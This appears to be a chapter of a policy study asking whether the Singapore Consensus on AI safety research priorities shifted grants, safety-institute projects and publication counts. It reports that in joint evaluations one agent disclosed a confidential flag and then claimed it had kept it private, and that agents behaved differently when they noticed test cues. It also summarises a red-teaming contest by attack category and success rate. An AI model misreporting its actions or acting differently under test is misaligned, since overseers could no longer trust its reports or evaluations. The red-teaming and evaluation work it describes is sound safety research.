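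The link between a research agenda and funding is much clearer in an earlier AI safety case. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter and a document on research priorities for making AI robust and beneficial. That same month, Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for such research. The institute invited proposals and in July announced about $7 million for 37 projects.

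Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, two of the three people who wrote the 2015 priorities, were also on the steering committee of the 2026 Consensus. They had seen how a list could influence research when the organisation that published it also funded the grants. Nobody had to persuade a ministry to fund the work, and applicants could read the priorities alongside the grant terms.

This was an allocation, and few funders were paying for AI safety research in 2015, so there is a stronger case than for any of Singapore's grants that the money paid for research that would not have happened otherwise. The case is incomplete because Musk was already worried about AI and might have paid for similar research if nobody had written the list. Some of the winners might also have done part of the work with other money.

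The grants were also small. The seven million dollars was split across 37 projects, an average of about $190,000 each, which is far less than Myers estimated it takes to get a biomedical scientist to change subject. A grant of that size was more likely to pay for a student or let someone pursue an existing interest than to make an established professor switch. Because the field had very few researchers, supporting those students may have been the grants' most important effect.

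## National AI safety institutes and their joint projects

Besides issuing grants, governments can change research by giving their own scientists new topics. Many of the government scientists who could take up topics from the Singapore Consensus work in national AI safety institutes (AISIs), which are government-backed bodies that test AI systems or study their safety. Song and colleagues list staff from the British, French, Japanese, Korean and Singaporean institutes among the contributors to the 2025 edition, along with an official from the EU AI Office. Any of these contributors could have proposed a project on a listed topic when they returned home in April 2025.

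Plans for joint research and testing predate the scientists' first meeting in Singapore. Five months earlier, in November 2024, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a forum for joint projects, in San Francisco. The network's *Mission Statement* (2024) promises "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety". NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024) lists the four areas the members chose: safety research, good testing practice, common approaches to matters such as interpreting test results, and wider sharing of information.

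### What changed after May 2025

A full comparison would need each institute's work plans from before and after May 2025 and the reasons for any changes. The institutes' joint projects cover fewer topics, but their documentation usually includes dates and reasons.

| Member | Before May 2025 | Since May 2025 | Stated reason for the newer work | Is the Consensus mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Challenge Fund priorities; helped lead the first joint test | Coordinator of the network, December 2025 | To help partners develop rigorous tests of advanced AI | Not in the announcement |
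| Singapore | Tests for cultural bias, November 2024 | Tests for data leaks, January 2026 | Problems that came up in an earlier joint test | No |
| Korea | Pledge for research on detecting synthetic content, November 2024 | Tests for data leaks with Singapore, January 2026 | Problems that came up in an earlier joint test | No |
| Japan | Took part in Singapore's tests for cultural bias | Took part in Singapore's tests for data leaks, January 2026 | Concern about users' and companies' data | Not in the stated aims |
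| Canada | Founding member of the network | Helped lead a research agenda on synthetic content, July 2025 | Gaps in the research | Not in the stated aims |
| France | Founding member of the network | Advice for evaluators with limited resources, 2026 | Open questions from a network post of February 2026 | Not in the network's announcement |
| EU | Founding member of the network | Supports the agenda on synthetic content | Gaps in the research | Not in the stated aims |
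| US | First chair of the network; helped lead the first joint test | Not among the supporters of the agenda on synthetic content | None given | Not applicable |

These are individual projects, so an institute may have taken up other topics from the Consensus in its own plans. China isn't a member of the network, and its institutes don't appear in these documents. Two researchers from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, contributed to the 2026 edition, but that doesn't show whether the academy's work has changed.

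The most visible change was to the network. At a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, the members confirmed its new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became coordinator. The timing could suggest that the Consensus influenced the change, because its 2025 edition had a section on the science of measurement.

But the network's members had already made testing a priority in November 2024, and their first joint test had shown how much small differences in method can affect a result. The 2026 edition of the Consensus dropped its section on measurement just as the network was giving measurement more prominence.

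The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) explains the network's new name by saying that the science of measurement must keep pace with the technology. Politics probably also played a part. MLex's *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* treats the change as part of a pattern. BABL AI's *International AI Safety Coalition Renames Itself to Emphasize AI Evaluation Science* reports that the British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its own name in February 2025, two months before the first exchange, to emphasise national security.

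The American institute was also under political pressure. When the network met in November 2024, TIME reported that it was unclear what Donald Trump's election victory would mean for the institute. In June 2025 his administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An institute that has just dropped "safety" from its name might avoid citing a document called "Global AI Safety Research Priorities" even if its staff found it useful. The lack of citations is therefore weaker evidence here than it would be for a university.

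Another likely cause is that companies released many more AI agents in 2025. Institutes that test AI systems would probably have started testing agents even without the Consensus.

### When the influence runs the other way

The priorities of the institute's Challenge Fund were a source for the 2025 edition of the Consensus, so any later British plan that resembles the Consensus may simply continue the institute's earlier work.

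Shared contributors can create the same problem. Kihyuk Nam and Taewhi Lee of the Korean institute contributed to the 2025 edition and took part in a joint test of AI agents, whose results the network published that July. If they had argued in Singapore for more research on agents, the Consensus would reflect an interest they already had.

The institutes may also have influenced the second edition. In November 2024 the network chose synthetic content as the subject of its first research agenda, citing child sexual abuse material and non-consensual sexual images as examples of harm. In July 2026 the second edition included AI-generated sexual abuse material and nudification in one of its three critical priorities. The writers may have learned from the network, or both groups may have been responding to the same abuse.

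An institute taking up a new topic would be better evidence that the Consensus influenced its work. If the Korean institute had first taken up formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) soon after its staff discussed it in Singapore, its earlier agenda couldn't have explained the choice. None of the projects in the table fits this pattern.

### The network's own research agenda

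The synthetic-content agenda is itself a consensus research agenda, and it makes a useful comparison because it came with money. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Research Agenda on Risks from Synthetic Content* covers four questions:

- how well the safeguards inside AI models prevent harmful content, and how to improve them
- how to evaluate watermarks and other ways of showing where content came from
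- how synthetic content spreads, and what it does to public trust
- which new methods could help people to identify it

Some of the suggested topics are specific, such as text watermarks that survive translation. But the network describes the list as "neither exhaustive nor ranked by importance", and it doesn't bind the members. Nine of them say they will use it as a reference when they plan their work, which is more than any government has promised for the Consensus. The United States isn't one of the nine, although it chaired the meeting where the agenda was announced. It also attended the July 2025 meeting for which the network published the agenda, according to the Australian government (2025).

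In November 2024 governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for the agenda. The figure appears to include only the first year of two annual pledges:

| Funder | Pledge counted in the total |
|---|---|
| USAID, the American aid agency | $3.8 million |
| Knight Foundation | $3 million |
| Korea | $1.8 million, the first of four equal years |
| Australia | $1.42 million a year |
| AI Safety Fund | $1 million |
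| Omidyar Network | $0.25 million |
| Total | $11.27 million |

With all four years of the Korean pledge, the total would be 11.27 + 5.4 = $16.67 million.

It is unclear how much of this money would have been pledged without the agenda. NIST presents the pledges as a response to the agenda, but it announced both on the same day, so the funders must have made their decisions before the announcement. Australia "is investing" its money through its national science agency, which may mean the work was already under way. USAID's money was for responsible AI in its partner countries, and synthetic content was only one possible use. The Trump administration closed USAID in 2025, so some of its money may never have reached researchers. The Knight Foundation's $3 million is a stronger case, because the foundation reserved it for scholarship in line with the agenda.

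Korea and Australia were members of the network, so they pledged money for an agenda they had helped choose. Contributors to the Singapore Consensus took part as individuals and couldn't pledge money on behalf of their governments. This may explain why the network's agenda had pledges from the start and the Consensus didn't, even though both are unranked lists.

### Three rounds of joint testing

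The network's joint tests also began before the Consensus. American, British and Singaporean experts led the first test, which the network finished by November 2024. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, its ability to work in several languages, and whether it invented facts instead of relying on a text it was given. The test was a pilot for a larger exercise before the Paris summit of February 2025.

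The third round tested AI agents. Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those for cybersecurity. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists participants from nine members, all except the United States. Singapore AISI's *Evaluation Report on "Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains"* describes the exercise as continuing the first two rounds. The results came out in July 2025, about two months after the first edition of the Consensus, so the institutes had probably chosen the subject before the scientists met in April.

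The testers found that agents could mishandle sensitive data even when nobody was trying to trick them. They also found that obviously fake details, such as the email address bob@example.com, made agents behave as if they were in a test, so it was hard to predict what they would do in a real office.

In 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guide to good testing practice. The guide explains to outside evaluators how to choose a benchmark, make results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities, and keep proper records. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it builds on earlier publications, especially one from NIST. The guide overlaps in subject with the first edition's section on measurement, but the network had planned to develop good testing practice since its launch.

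### Singapore and Korea test for data leaks

The clearest example of a new project after the first exchange is the Singaporean and Korean institutes' evaluation of whether AI agents leak data during routine work. Singapore AISI published the first results on 19 January 2026 in *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks*. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh et al., 2026) followed in June with a fuller study of 12 tasks and different models.

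In one task, the agent acts as an assistant who has to arrange a second meeting with another company and circulate notes from the first. The notes contain a private remark about possibly suing that company. The agent has to send everyone a summary that omits the remark and remind only its own colleagues about the possible lawsuit. Other tasks include booking a flight, welcoming new employees and moving code from a private repository to a public one.

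Each institute designed six tasks, and both ran all 12 on their own systems. Each tested three models ten times per task, for a total of 720 runs across the two institutes. A fourth model played the user and graded each run on 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria, some for doing the task correctly and others for handling the data safely. A safety criterion counted only if the agent got far enough in the task for it to apply, so an agent that never sent an email got no credit for leaving a password out of it.

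This table combines the results for all 12 tasks, leaving out 17 of Singapore's runs that reached a limit on their length:

| Model | Tested by | Fully correct | Fully safe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (closed) | Singapore | 54% | 49% | 19% |
| A (closed) | Korea | 56% | 49% | 18% |
| B (closed) | Singapore | 66% | 81% | 48% |
| B (closed) | Korea | 51% | 77% | 33% |
| C (open-weight) | Singapore | 57% | 46% | 21% |
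| C (open-weight) | Korea | 47% | 43% | 23% |

Even the best model got everything right in fewer than half of its runs. Most failures were partial, since every model met at least 74% of the correctness criteria and 80% of the safety criteria in each set of tasks.

An agent could also complete a task correctly and still leak data. In one task, a pushy customer asked about a delayed laptop, including who supplied it and at what price. In Singapore's runs, models A and C met every criterion for correctness but never completed the task without a safety failure. In another task, an agent told a customer about a confidential risk flag on her account and then reported that it had kept the flag private.

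The two institutes got different results for the same models and tasks. Model B was fully correct and safe in 48% of Singapore's runs and 33% of Korea's. The gap was larger in January, when the best model in that round scored 39% in Singapore and 8% in Korea. A single institute would have missed the discrepancy, which is a good reason to run such tests jointly.

The automatic grading seems to have improved. In January, people who checked a sample disagreed with the grader on 18% of the safety criteria at both institutes. In June the rate was 0.5% in Singapore and 4.7% in Korea, although the tasks and models had also changed.

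The evaluation came after the first edition of the Consensus, but that is the only one of the four checks for influence it passes. Baek and colleagues don't mention the Consensus in their text or references. The Consensus calls for better evaluations of AI systems, but so did many earlier documents, and the study uses none of the Consensus's distinctive ideas or labels. The evaluation also has another clear cause, because both published accounts trace it to problems with sensitive data in the network's third joint test. All four Korean authors had worked on that test, and none of the study's eight authors contributed to either edition of the Consensus.

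The Consensus could still have made it easier for the institutes to get approval, since staff from both contributed to it. A project proposal from the second half of 2025 could show this. The influence could also have gone the other way, since the first results came out four months before the second exchange, which paid special attention to the risks of AI agents.

### Singapore's red-teaming challenges

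Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2024) describes the first challenge, which began on 5 November 2024. Experts from nine Asian countries tested four language models, including Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama, for harmful stereotypes about social groups. More than 300 people from seven countries took part online, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report*.

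The second challenge, held from 19 to 21 January 2026, focused instead on data leaks. According to IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), more than 80 experts from 14 countries took part. The partners included Japan's AI safety institute and Concordia AI from China. In a three-hour contest, participants tried to extract secret text from seven simulated apps in English and in a language from their own region, in either order.

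IMDA sorted the attacks into four kinds and measured how often each succeeded:

| What the attack exploited | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker understanding of some languages or phrasings | 48% | 59% |
| The way a model splits text into small units | 22% | 53% |
| Politeness, authority or cultural norms | 38% | 26% |
| Instructions that distract the app from its own rules | 46% | 47% |

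IMDA concludes that safeguards tuned in English don't protect other languages well enough. The results support this for two of the four kinds of attack. Of the other two, one worked less often in regional languages and the other worked about equally often. The apps ran on only two models, both with about 27 billion parameters, so the rates may not apply to the leading commercial systems.

The Consensus can't have prompted the series, which started in 2024, but it could have prompted the change of subject. IMDA says it chose data leaks because people use AI apps directly and these apps may not protect personal and company data. Singapore had also just led the tests for leaks in the network's third round, and its institute published the first results with Korea on the day the second challenge opened. Singapore's earlier work is therefore a more likely source of the new subject than the Consensus.

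### Which projects could have come from an exchange

The main joint projects fall into those that began before the first exchange and those that began after it:

| Project | Began before the first exchange? | Stated origin | Likelier cause than the Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic-content agenda | Yes | Gaps in the research | Harm from AI-generated content |
| Joint tests | Yes | Problems with testing methods across languages and cultures | The network's own plans for testing |
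| Red-teaming challenges | Yes, but with a different subject | Worries about bias, then about data leaks | Singapore's other tests |
| Singapore–Korea evaluation | No | The third joint test | The third joint test |
| Guide to testing practice | The aim did; the guide came in 2026 | Earlier guidance, above all from NIST | The network's founding aims |
| Companion report on AI agents | No | The second exchange | None |

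Only the companion report, part of the second edition of the Consensus, clearly came from an exchange. It probably would not exist without that exchange, but it describes existing practice and contains no new experiments.

The Singaporean institute's web page for *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also briefly summarizes the Korean evaluation and the second red-teaming challenge. Neither summary presents the project as a result of the Consensus. The summaries are only a few sentences long, but the host government had good reason to advertise such a link if one existed.

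### Projects across the US–China divide

There is no publicly known research project between American and Chinese universities or companies that began after May 2025 and credits the Consensus. One may exist, since both sides could have political reasons to keep it quiet.

The red-teaming challenges come closest to cooperation of this kind. In 2026 Concordia AI brought testers from China, and IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) lists Google as a supporting developer. But the University of Tokyo (2024) reported that China had already taken part in the first challenge, which IMDA organised with Humane Intelligence, a New York non-profit, so this cooperation began about half a year before the first exchange.

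Singapore's role as host may matter more to projects like these than the Consensus does. IMDA invited each partner separately and asked it to nominate five people, so Concordia AI could send testers without making an agreement with Google or any other American organisation. Laboratories in Beijing and Boston could join a study in the same way, with Singapore running the experiments and sharing the results with both.

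## What researchers published before and after

If the Singapore Consensus has changed what researchers work on, their papers should eventually reflect it, even if no grant call or institute cites the Consensus. But papers are presented months after they are submitted, and AI safety was already changing quickly before the scientists met in Singapore. A rise in papers on a topic the Consensus lists could therefore have begun before the Consensus existed.

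### How fast the field was growing

Two recent counts used language models to find safety papers accepted at large conferences. One, the dataset used for the earlier estimate of selectivity, covers ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the main machine-learning conferences. A model sorted 55,794 papers from 2019 to 2026 by title and abstract into four categories: safety, ethics and fairness, reliability and explanation, and general capabilities.

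Silva covered those three conferences and seven others. The first pass found 3,172 possible safety papers, and the second removed those that treated safety as a side issue, leaving 2,182. Silva then had a second model, from another developer, label samples of the papers. The two models made the same decision to keep or drop a paper in 98% of cases in the first pass, and put 85% of papers in the same broad group of topics in the second.

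*A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history of the field based on dated events, grants and publications, offers a third count. It uses search terms to find safety papers on the preprint server arXiv, where researchers can post work without waiting for a conference. In this table, the percentages are shares of all accepted papers:

| Year | Three conferences | Silva's ten conferences | Preprints |
|---|---|---|---|
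| 2020 | 26 (0.7%) | 34 (0.5%) | – |
| 2021 | 31 (0.7%) | – | 351 |
| 2022 | 48 (1.0%) | – | 427 |
| 2023 | 101 (1.5%) | 160 (1.5%) | 890 |
| 2024 | 370 (4.2%) | 580 (4.0%) | 2,191 |
| 2025 | 744 (6.1%) | 1,282 (6.4%) | 3,813 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 (8.3%) | – | – |

In all three counts, the number of papers grew fastest between 2023 and 2024, before the Consensus existed. The two conference counts are similar in the share of papers they classify as safety research, but both used models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so they may contain some of the same mistakes.

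*Still a drop in the bucket*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, finds even earlier growth. It uses a much broader definition of safety and estimates that researchers released about 45,000 safety articles between 2018 and 2023. Annual output grew by 312% over that period, with an especially large jump in 2023.

The safety share at the three conferences rose by 1.9 percentage points in 2025. The same rise in 2026 would have brought it to 8.0%, and the actual figure was 8.3%. The difference is about 40 papers, which could easily be chance. The 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, which hasn't taken place yet, but the three conferences have had similar safety shares, so this probably doesn't distort the figure much.

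### Which conferences could show an effect

SCAI published the first edition on 8 May 2025. Researchers could respond to it in a conference paper only if they had time to do the work before the submission deadline.

| Conference | Submission deadline | Distance from the first edition |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | October 2024 | 7 months before |
| ICML 2025 | End of January 2025 | 3 months before |
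| NeurIPS 2025 | Mid-May 2025 | 1 week after |
| ICLR 2026 | Late September 2025 | 4½ months after |
| ICML 2026 | End of January 2026 | 8½ months after |
| NeurIPS 2026 | May 2026 | 12 months after |

Researchers submitting to NeurIPS 2025 had a week between the Consensus's publication and the deadline, enough time to add a citation but not to start a new project. Almost all the 2025 papers therefore belong to the period before the Consensus, even though the conference took place in December. Silva's count ends in 2025, so it can provide a baseline but can't show whether the Consensus had an effect.

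ICLR 2026 is the first of these conferences where the list could have had an effect, though only on quick projects. Someone who read the list in May would have had to choose a topic, run the experiments and write them up by September. Researchers had four more months before the ICML 2026 deadline. A project that needed a new grant or a new doctoral student would probably have missed both deadlines.

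### Topics were already shifting

Silva found that research on understanding how models work fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, while work on robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling rose from 18% to 60%. Much of this growth came from research on attacking chat models, safeguarding them, and training them to behave as intended. The Consensus covers all these topics, but researchers had probably begun nearly all of this work before it came out, so it probably did not cause most of the growth.

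The 2020 shares are also unreliable because Silva found only 34 safety papers that year. The 55.9% share was 19 papers, and with so few papers in total, the underlying share could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 71%. A topic's share can also fall while its number of papers grows. The 55.9% share fell to 32.5% in 2025, but that was about 417 of 1,282 papers, more than 20 times the number in 2020. Agent foundations fell from 17.6% to 0.6%, but its number of papers rose from 6 to about 8.

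The three-conference dataset shows a different history, with adversarial robustness the largest topic from 2020 to 2022 and interpretability overtaking it in 2023. Definitions probably explain much of the disagreement, since Silva classifies work on the robustness of narrow image-recognition models as reliability research, not safety research.

*A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts 257 preprints on mechanistic interpretability and closely related methods in 2024 and 657 in 2025. That number grew by a factor of 2.6, while the total number of safety preprints grew by a factor of 1.7. Interpretability therefore made up a growing share of safety preprints, although its share of the field shrank by another measure, which covers a different period.

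The two conference counts also disagree about how common some topics are:

| Topic | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Silva's ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 (28.2%) | 761 (34.9%) |
| Red-teaming | 286 (12.3%) | 422 (19.3%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 (12.8%) | 127 (5.8%) |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 (2.4%) | 11 (0.5%) |
| Monitoring | 53 (2.3%) | 18 (0.8%) |
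| Scheming and deception | 34 (1.5%) | 14 (0.6%) |
| Control | 9 (0.4%) | 2 (0.1%) |

Some of these gaps come from differences in the conferences and years covered. But Silva also puts 91 papers in a separate category for evaluations of harm and trustworthiness, and some of those might count as dangerous-capability evaluations under another scheme. Anyone who compares topics before and after the Consensus has to use the same scheme throughout.

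### How large a change would have to be

Topic shares vary from year to year even when researchers' interests stay the same. This formula estimates how much a share must change to stand out from chance:

*smallest noticeable change ≈ 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]*

Here *p* is the topic's usual share, and *n₁* and *n₂* are the number of safety papers in each of the two years. The factor 1.96 sets the conventional threshold, which chance alone would cross in about one comparison in 20.

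The three-conference dataset has 744 safety papers for 2025 and 999 for 2026. For a topic with a 2% share, the formula gives 1.96 × √[0.0196 × 0.00235] ≈ 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points. The topic would have had about 15 papers in 2025. It would need about 33 in 2026 to raise its share by that much, compared with 20 to keep its share the same.

That estimate is slightly too low because it ignores that a larger share also varies more. Allowing for this raises the threshold to about 1.5 points. A real increase of exactly that size would still go unnoticed about half the time, since chance can also lower the observed number. The true increase would have to be about 2.4 points, more than doubling the topic's share, to have an 80% chance of being noticed.

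Large topics need a smaller proportional change than small ones, but that change involves more papers. Interpretability, with 28% of the dataset, would have to gain or lose about 4.3 percentage points, or 43 papers in 2026. A very small topic with two papers in 2025 would need about 13 in 2026.

If an analyst tests all 17 topics, there is a roughly 58% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁷) that at least one will cross the threshold even if nothing has changed. A stricter threshold can correct for this, but a topic with a 2% share would then have to gain about 2.0 points instead of 1.3. The analyst could avoid the stricter threshold by naming one topic in advance.

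These calculations assume that the model labels papers equally well in both years. The two conference counts differ by 1.9 points on dangerous-capability evaluations, which is more than the change an analyst would be looking for. Switching to a newer model halfway through could easily look like an effect of the Consensus.

### Why a rise would not identify the cause

If dangerous-capability evaluations, a topic on the Consensus list, rose from 2.4% of safety papers to 5%, the change would be large enough to notice, but it could be due to new government funding rather than the Consensus. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* found no itemised grants for the topic before 2024 and about $96.7 million after that, nearly all in 2024 and 2025. Most of the money came from government bodies in Canada, Australia and the EU. Papers it funded could appear at the same conferences as papers the Consensus inspired.

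Topics can also grow without much grant money. The same history records only about $1 million in itemised grants for interpretability, although grants without a stated topic and company salaries probably paid for much more. So an analyst can't subtract the effect of known grants from a topic's growth and attribute the rest to the list.

Relabelling could also produce a rise. Both conference counts rely on titles and abstracts, so if a researcher describes her usual robustness experiments as "tamper resistance for open-weight models", her papers might move from one category to another without any change in her work. An analyst would have to read the methods and results to distinguish relabelling from a change in research.

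New researchers also affect what the field publishes. For the three-conference dataset, the compilers searched the full texts for links to known safety organisations and funders, and found them in about 600 of roughly 2,300 papers. Open Philanthropy was credited in 120 papers, the Long-Term Future Fund in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had such a link, compared with 150 of 954, about 16%, in 2026. The search missed some links, but most of the field's recent growth clearly came from researchers without strong ties to these organisations.

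The Consensus would have to reach those researchers to have much effect on the totals. It can more easily reach its contributors' organisations, but papers from those organisations are harder to interpret because contributors may have recommended topics they already planned to study. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had staff among the contributors. Google DeepMind researchers appear on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI researchers on 74 and Anthropic researchers on 51.

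"Control" has a broader meaning in SCAI's first edition than in the three-conference dataset, so matching the list to the counts could mislead readers. In the dataset, control is a narrow topic with nine papers. SCAI's glossary uses the word for monitoring any finished system and intervening when necessary, and the control chapter also covers ecosystem monitoring and societal resilience. Adding the dataset's papers on monitoring and scalable oversight to the nine gives 226, or 9.7% of the total. Adding safeguards as well gives 425, or 18.3%. Nine more control papers would double the count for the narrow topic but hardly change the count for the broad one.

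### A better test

An analyst could plan a test of the second edition's effect before the results arrive. The test would pair topics that the edition added with similar topics it doesn't cover, and measure whether the added topics grow faster. Both kinds of topic should benefit from the growth of the field, so the difference between them would be better evidence of the list's effect than either increase alone.

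The difficulty is finding unlisted topics, since nearly all published safety research fits somewhere on the list. The best candidates are specific subjects that lost their own section or passage in 2026:

| Added or expanded in 2026 | Comparison | Why they are similar | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that notice they are being tested | Model organisms | Both study how models can hide a flaw | Recent models have made the first topic more urgent |
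| Cognitive science of models | Targeted model editing | Both draw on knowledge of how models work inside | The chapter's introduction still mentions editing |
| Section on open-weight models | Resistance to harmful distillation | Both concern what outsiders can do with a released model | The 2025 edition already covered tamper resistance |

These comparison topics were all on the 2025 list. If publications on the added topics grew faster, it could be because the Consensus promoted those topics or because it dropped the comparison topics. Including some topics that neither edition mentions would help distinguish these explanations.

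Cybersecurity and AI agents would be poor topics for a before-and-after comparison, because events alone would probably have increased research on both. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that new models raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. It also describes the agent program OpenClaw and its derivatives as the fastest-growing open-source projects in history.

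A fair test would need several precautions:

1. Choose and publish the pairs before counting any papers from after July 2026.
2. Match topics by their number of papers, recent growth, and need for computing power.
3. Have people who don't know a paper's date classify it from its methods and results.
4. Count established safety researchers separately from newcomers, and leave out contributors to the Consensus.
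5. Run the same comparison for the year before July 2026, when the added topics should not yet have pulled ahead.

The fifth precaution matters because the writers may have added topics that were already growing. If the added topics were growing faster than the others in 2025, the same pattern in 2027 would not show that the list had an effect.

A hypothetical example shows how many papers the test needs. If papers on the added topics rose from 60 to 120 and papers on the comparison topics rose from 60 to 90, only 30 of the 60 extra papers on the added topics would exceed the comparison group's growth. With so few papers, that difference could still be due to chance. At the same growth rates, the difference would just pass the usual threshold for statistical significance if each group started with 150 papers, and even that assumes that papers on the same topic vary independently.

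Conference papers alone may not provide enough cases, so the test should include preprints, which also have exact dates. If the conferences keep to their usual deadlines, submissions will close about six months after the second edition for ICML 2027 and about ten months after for NeurIPS 2027. A result before the end of 2027 would mostly describe projects that researchers could start and finish quickly.

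### How papers use the Consensus

Citations can show that researchers know about the Consensus, but not that it led them to a topic. Silva cites the 2025 edition to support a definition of AI safety and, together with Anthropic's recommended research directions, to build a list of 19 safety topics. The Consensus influenced how Silva sorted papers, but the citation isn't evidence that it set her research priorities, because her subject is what the field leaves out. O'Brien and colleagues cite the Consensus to explain why they ran their own survey, not as a list they followed.

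Silva based her topics partly on the Consensus, which also makes them a poor test of its coverage. They will fit its list well, and a subject that its writers overlooked may be missing from her topics too.

A raw citation count from a scholarly index would mix these uses with passing references in introductions. It could also combine citations of the two editions, because their titles are almost the same. Researchers could learn more by taking a random sample of citing papers and sorting the citations by whether they provide background, supply a definition or give a reason for studying the topic. If five papers in a sample of 100 gave the Consensus as a reason, the share among all citing papers would probably be between 2% and 11%.

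Even those five might overstate its influence. Researchers often write the introduction after they finish the experiments, and "the Singapore Consensus identifies this as a priority" is a convenient way to tell reviewers that a paper matters.

### Joint papers across borders

The Consensus might also bring researchers from different countries together without changing the totals for any topic. Detecting this would require data on how often they publish together, which national totals don't show. ETO reports that between 2018 and 2023, 30% of safety articles had authors at American organisations and 12% had authors at Chinese ones. Articles with both are included in both figures, so the share of US-Chinese articles could be anything from zero to 12%.

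Changes in the national totals also don't show whether there was more joint work, less or none at all. ETO's *AI safety* gives an American share of 36% for 2017 to 2022, compared with the later figure of 30%, while the Chinese share was 12% both times. ETO also leaves out articles published only in Chinese, so it probably undercounts the safety work that Chinese researchers do among themselves.

Collaboration was changing across AI research before the Consensus. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) covers 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024. They found that collaboration networks had become more complex, with clear differences between subfields. In machine learning, collaboration with industry shrank, while international collaboration was concentrated among fewer partners.

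Safety papers need to be compared with similar machine-learning papers. If the share with both American and Chinese authors rose from 6% to 8% in safety, and from 10% to 13% in the rest of machine learning, it would have grown by about a third in each, which would not suggest an effect specific to safety. If the share grew much faster on topics that the Consensus calls areas of mutual interest than on other safety topics, that would be a better reason to ask the researchers why they had worked together.

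### What researchers could say about their choices

Counting papers can't show why researchers chose their topics. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers. Its creator, a former quantitative trader new to AI safety, thinks that most researchers write papers to earn citations and build an academic reputation, and that few of the papers do much to reduce the danger from AI.

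That impression comes from reading summaries, not from the researchers' own accounts. The sample also leans towards the subjects of the roughly 350 papers it started from. Its creator collected about 8,000 papers that cited at least three of those, and kept the ones that Claude confidently judged to be about safety. The sample probably leaves out blog posts and other work outside the academic citation network.

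If reputation matters this much, a priority list will change what researchers work on mainly by changing what reviewers and hiring committees reward. A doctoral student might agree that a topic is important and still avoid it because she expects conferences to reject papers on it. Conference organisers could then have more influence than the Consensus, for example by creating a track for replications or negative results.

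A useful survey would ask people who began a safety project after May 2025 what else they considered and why they chose that project. It should ask this before mentioning the Consensus, since people who have just seen its name are more likely to say it influenced them. Those who name it could then share a dated proposal, an email to a supervisor or an earlier plan for a different project. Researchers who had heard of the Consensus and ignored it should answer the same questions, because their reasons could show whether they disagreed with its priorities or were unable to change topic.
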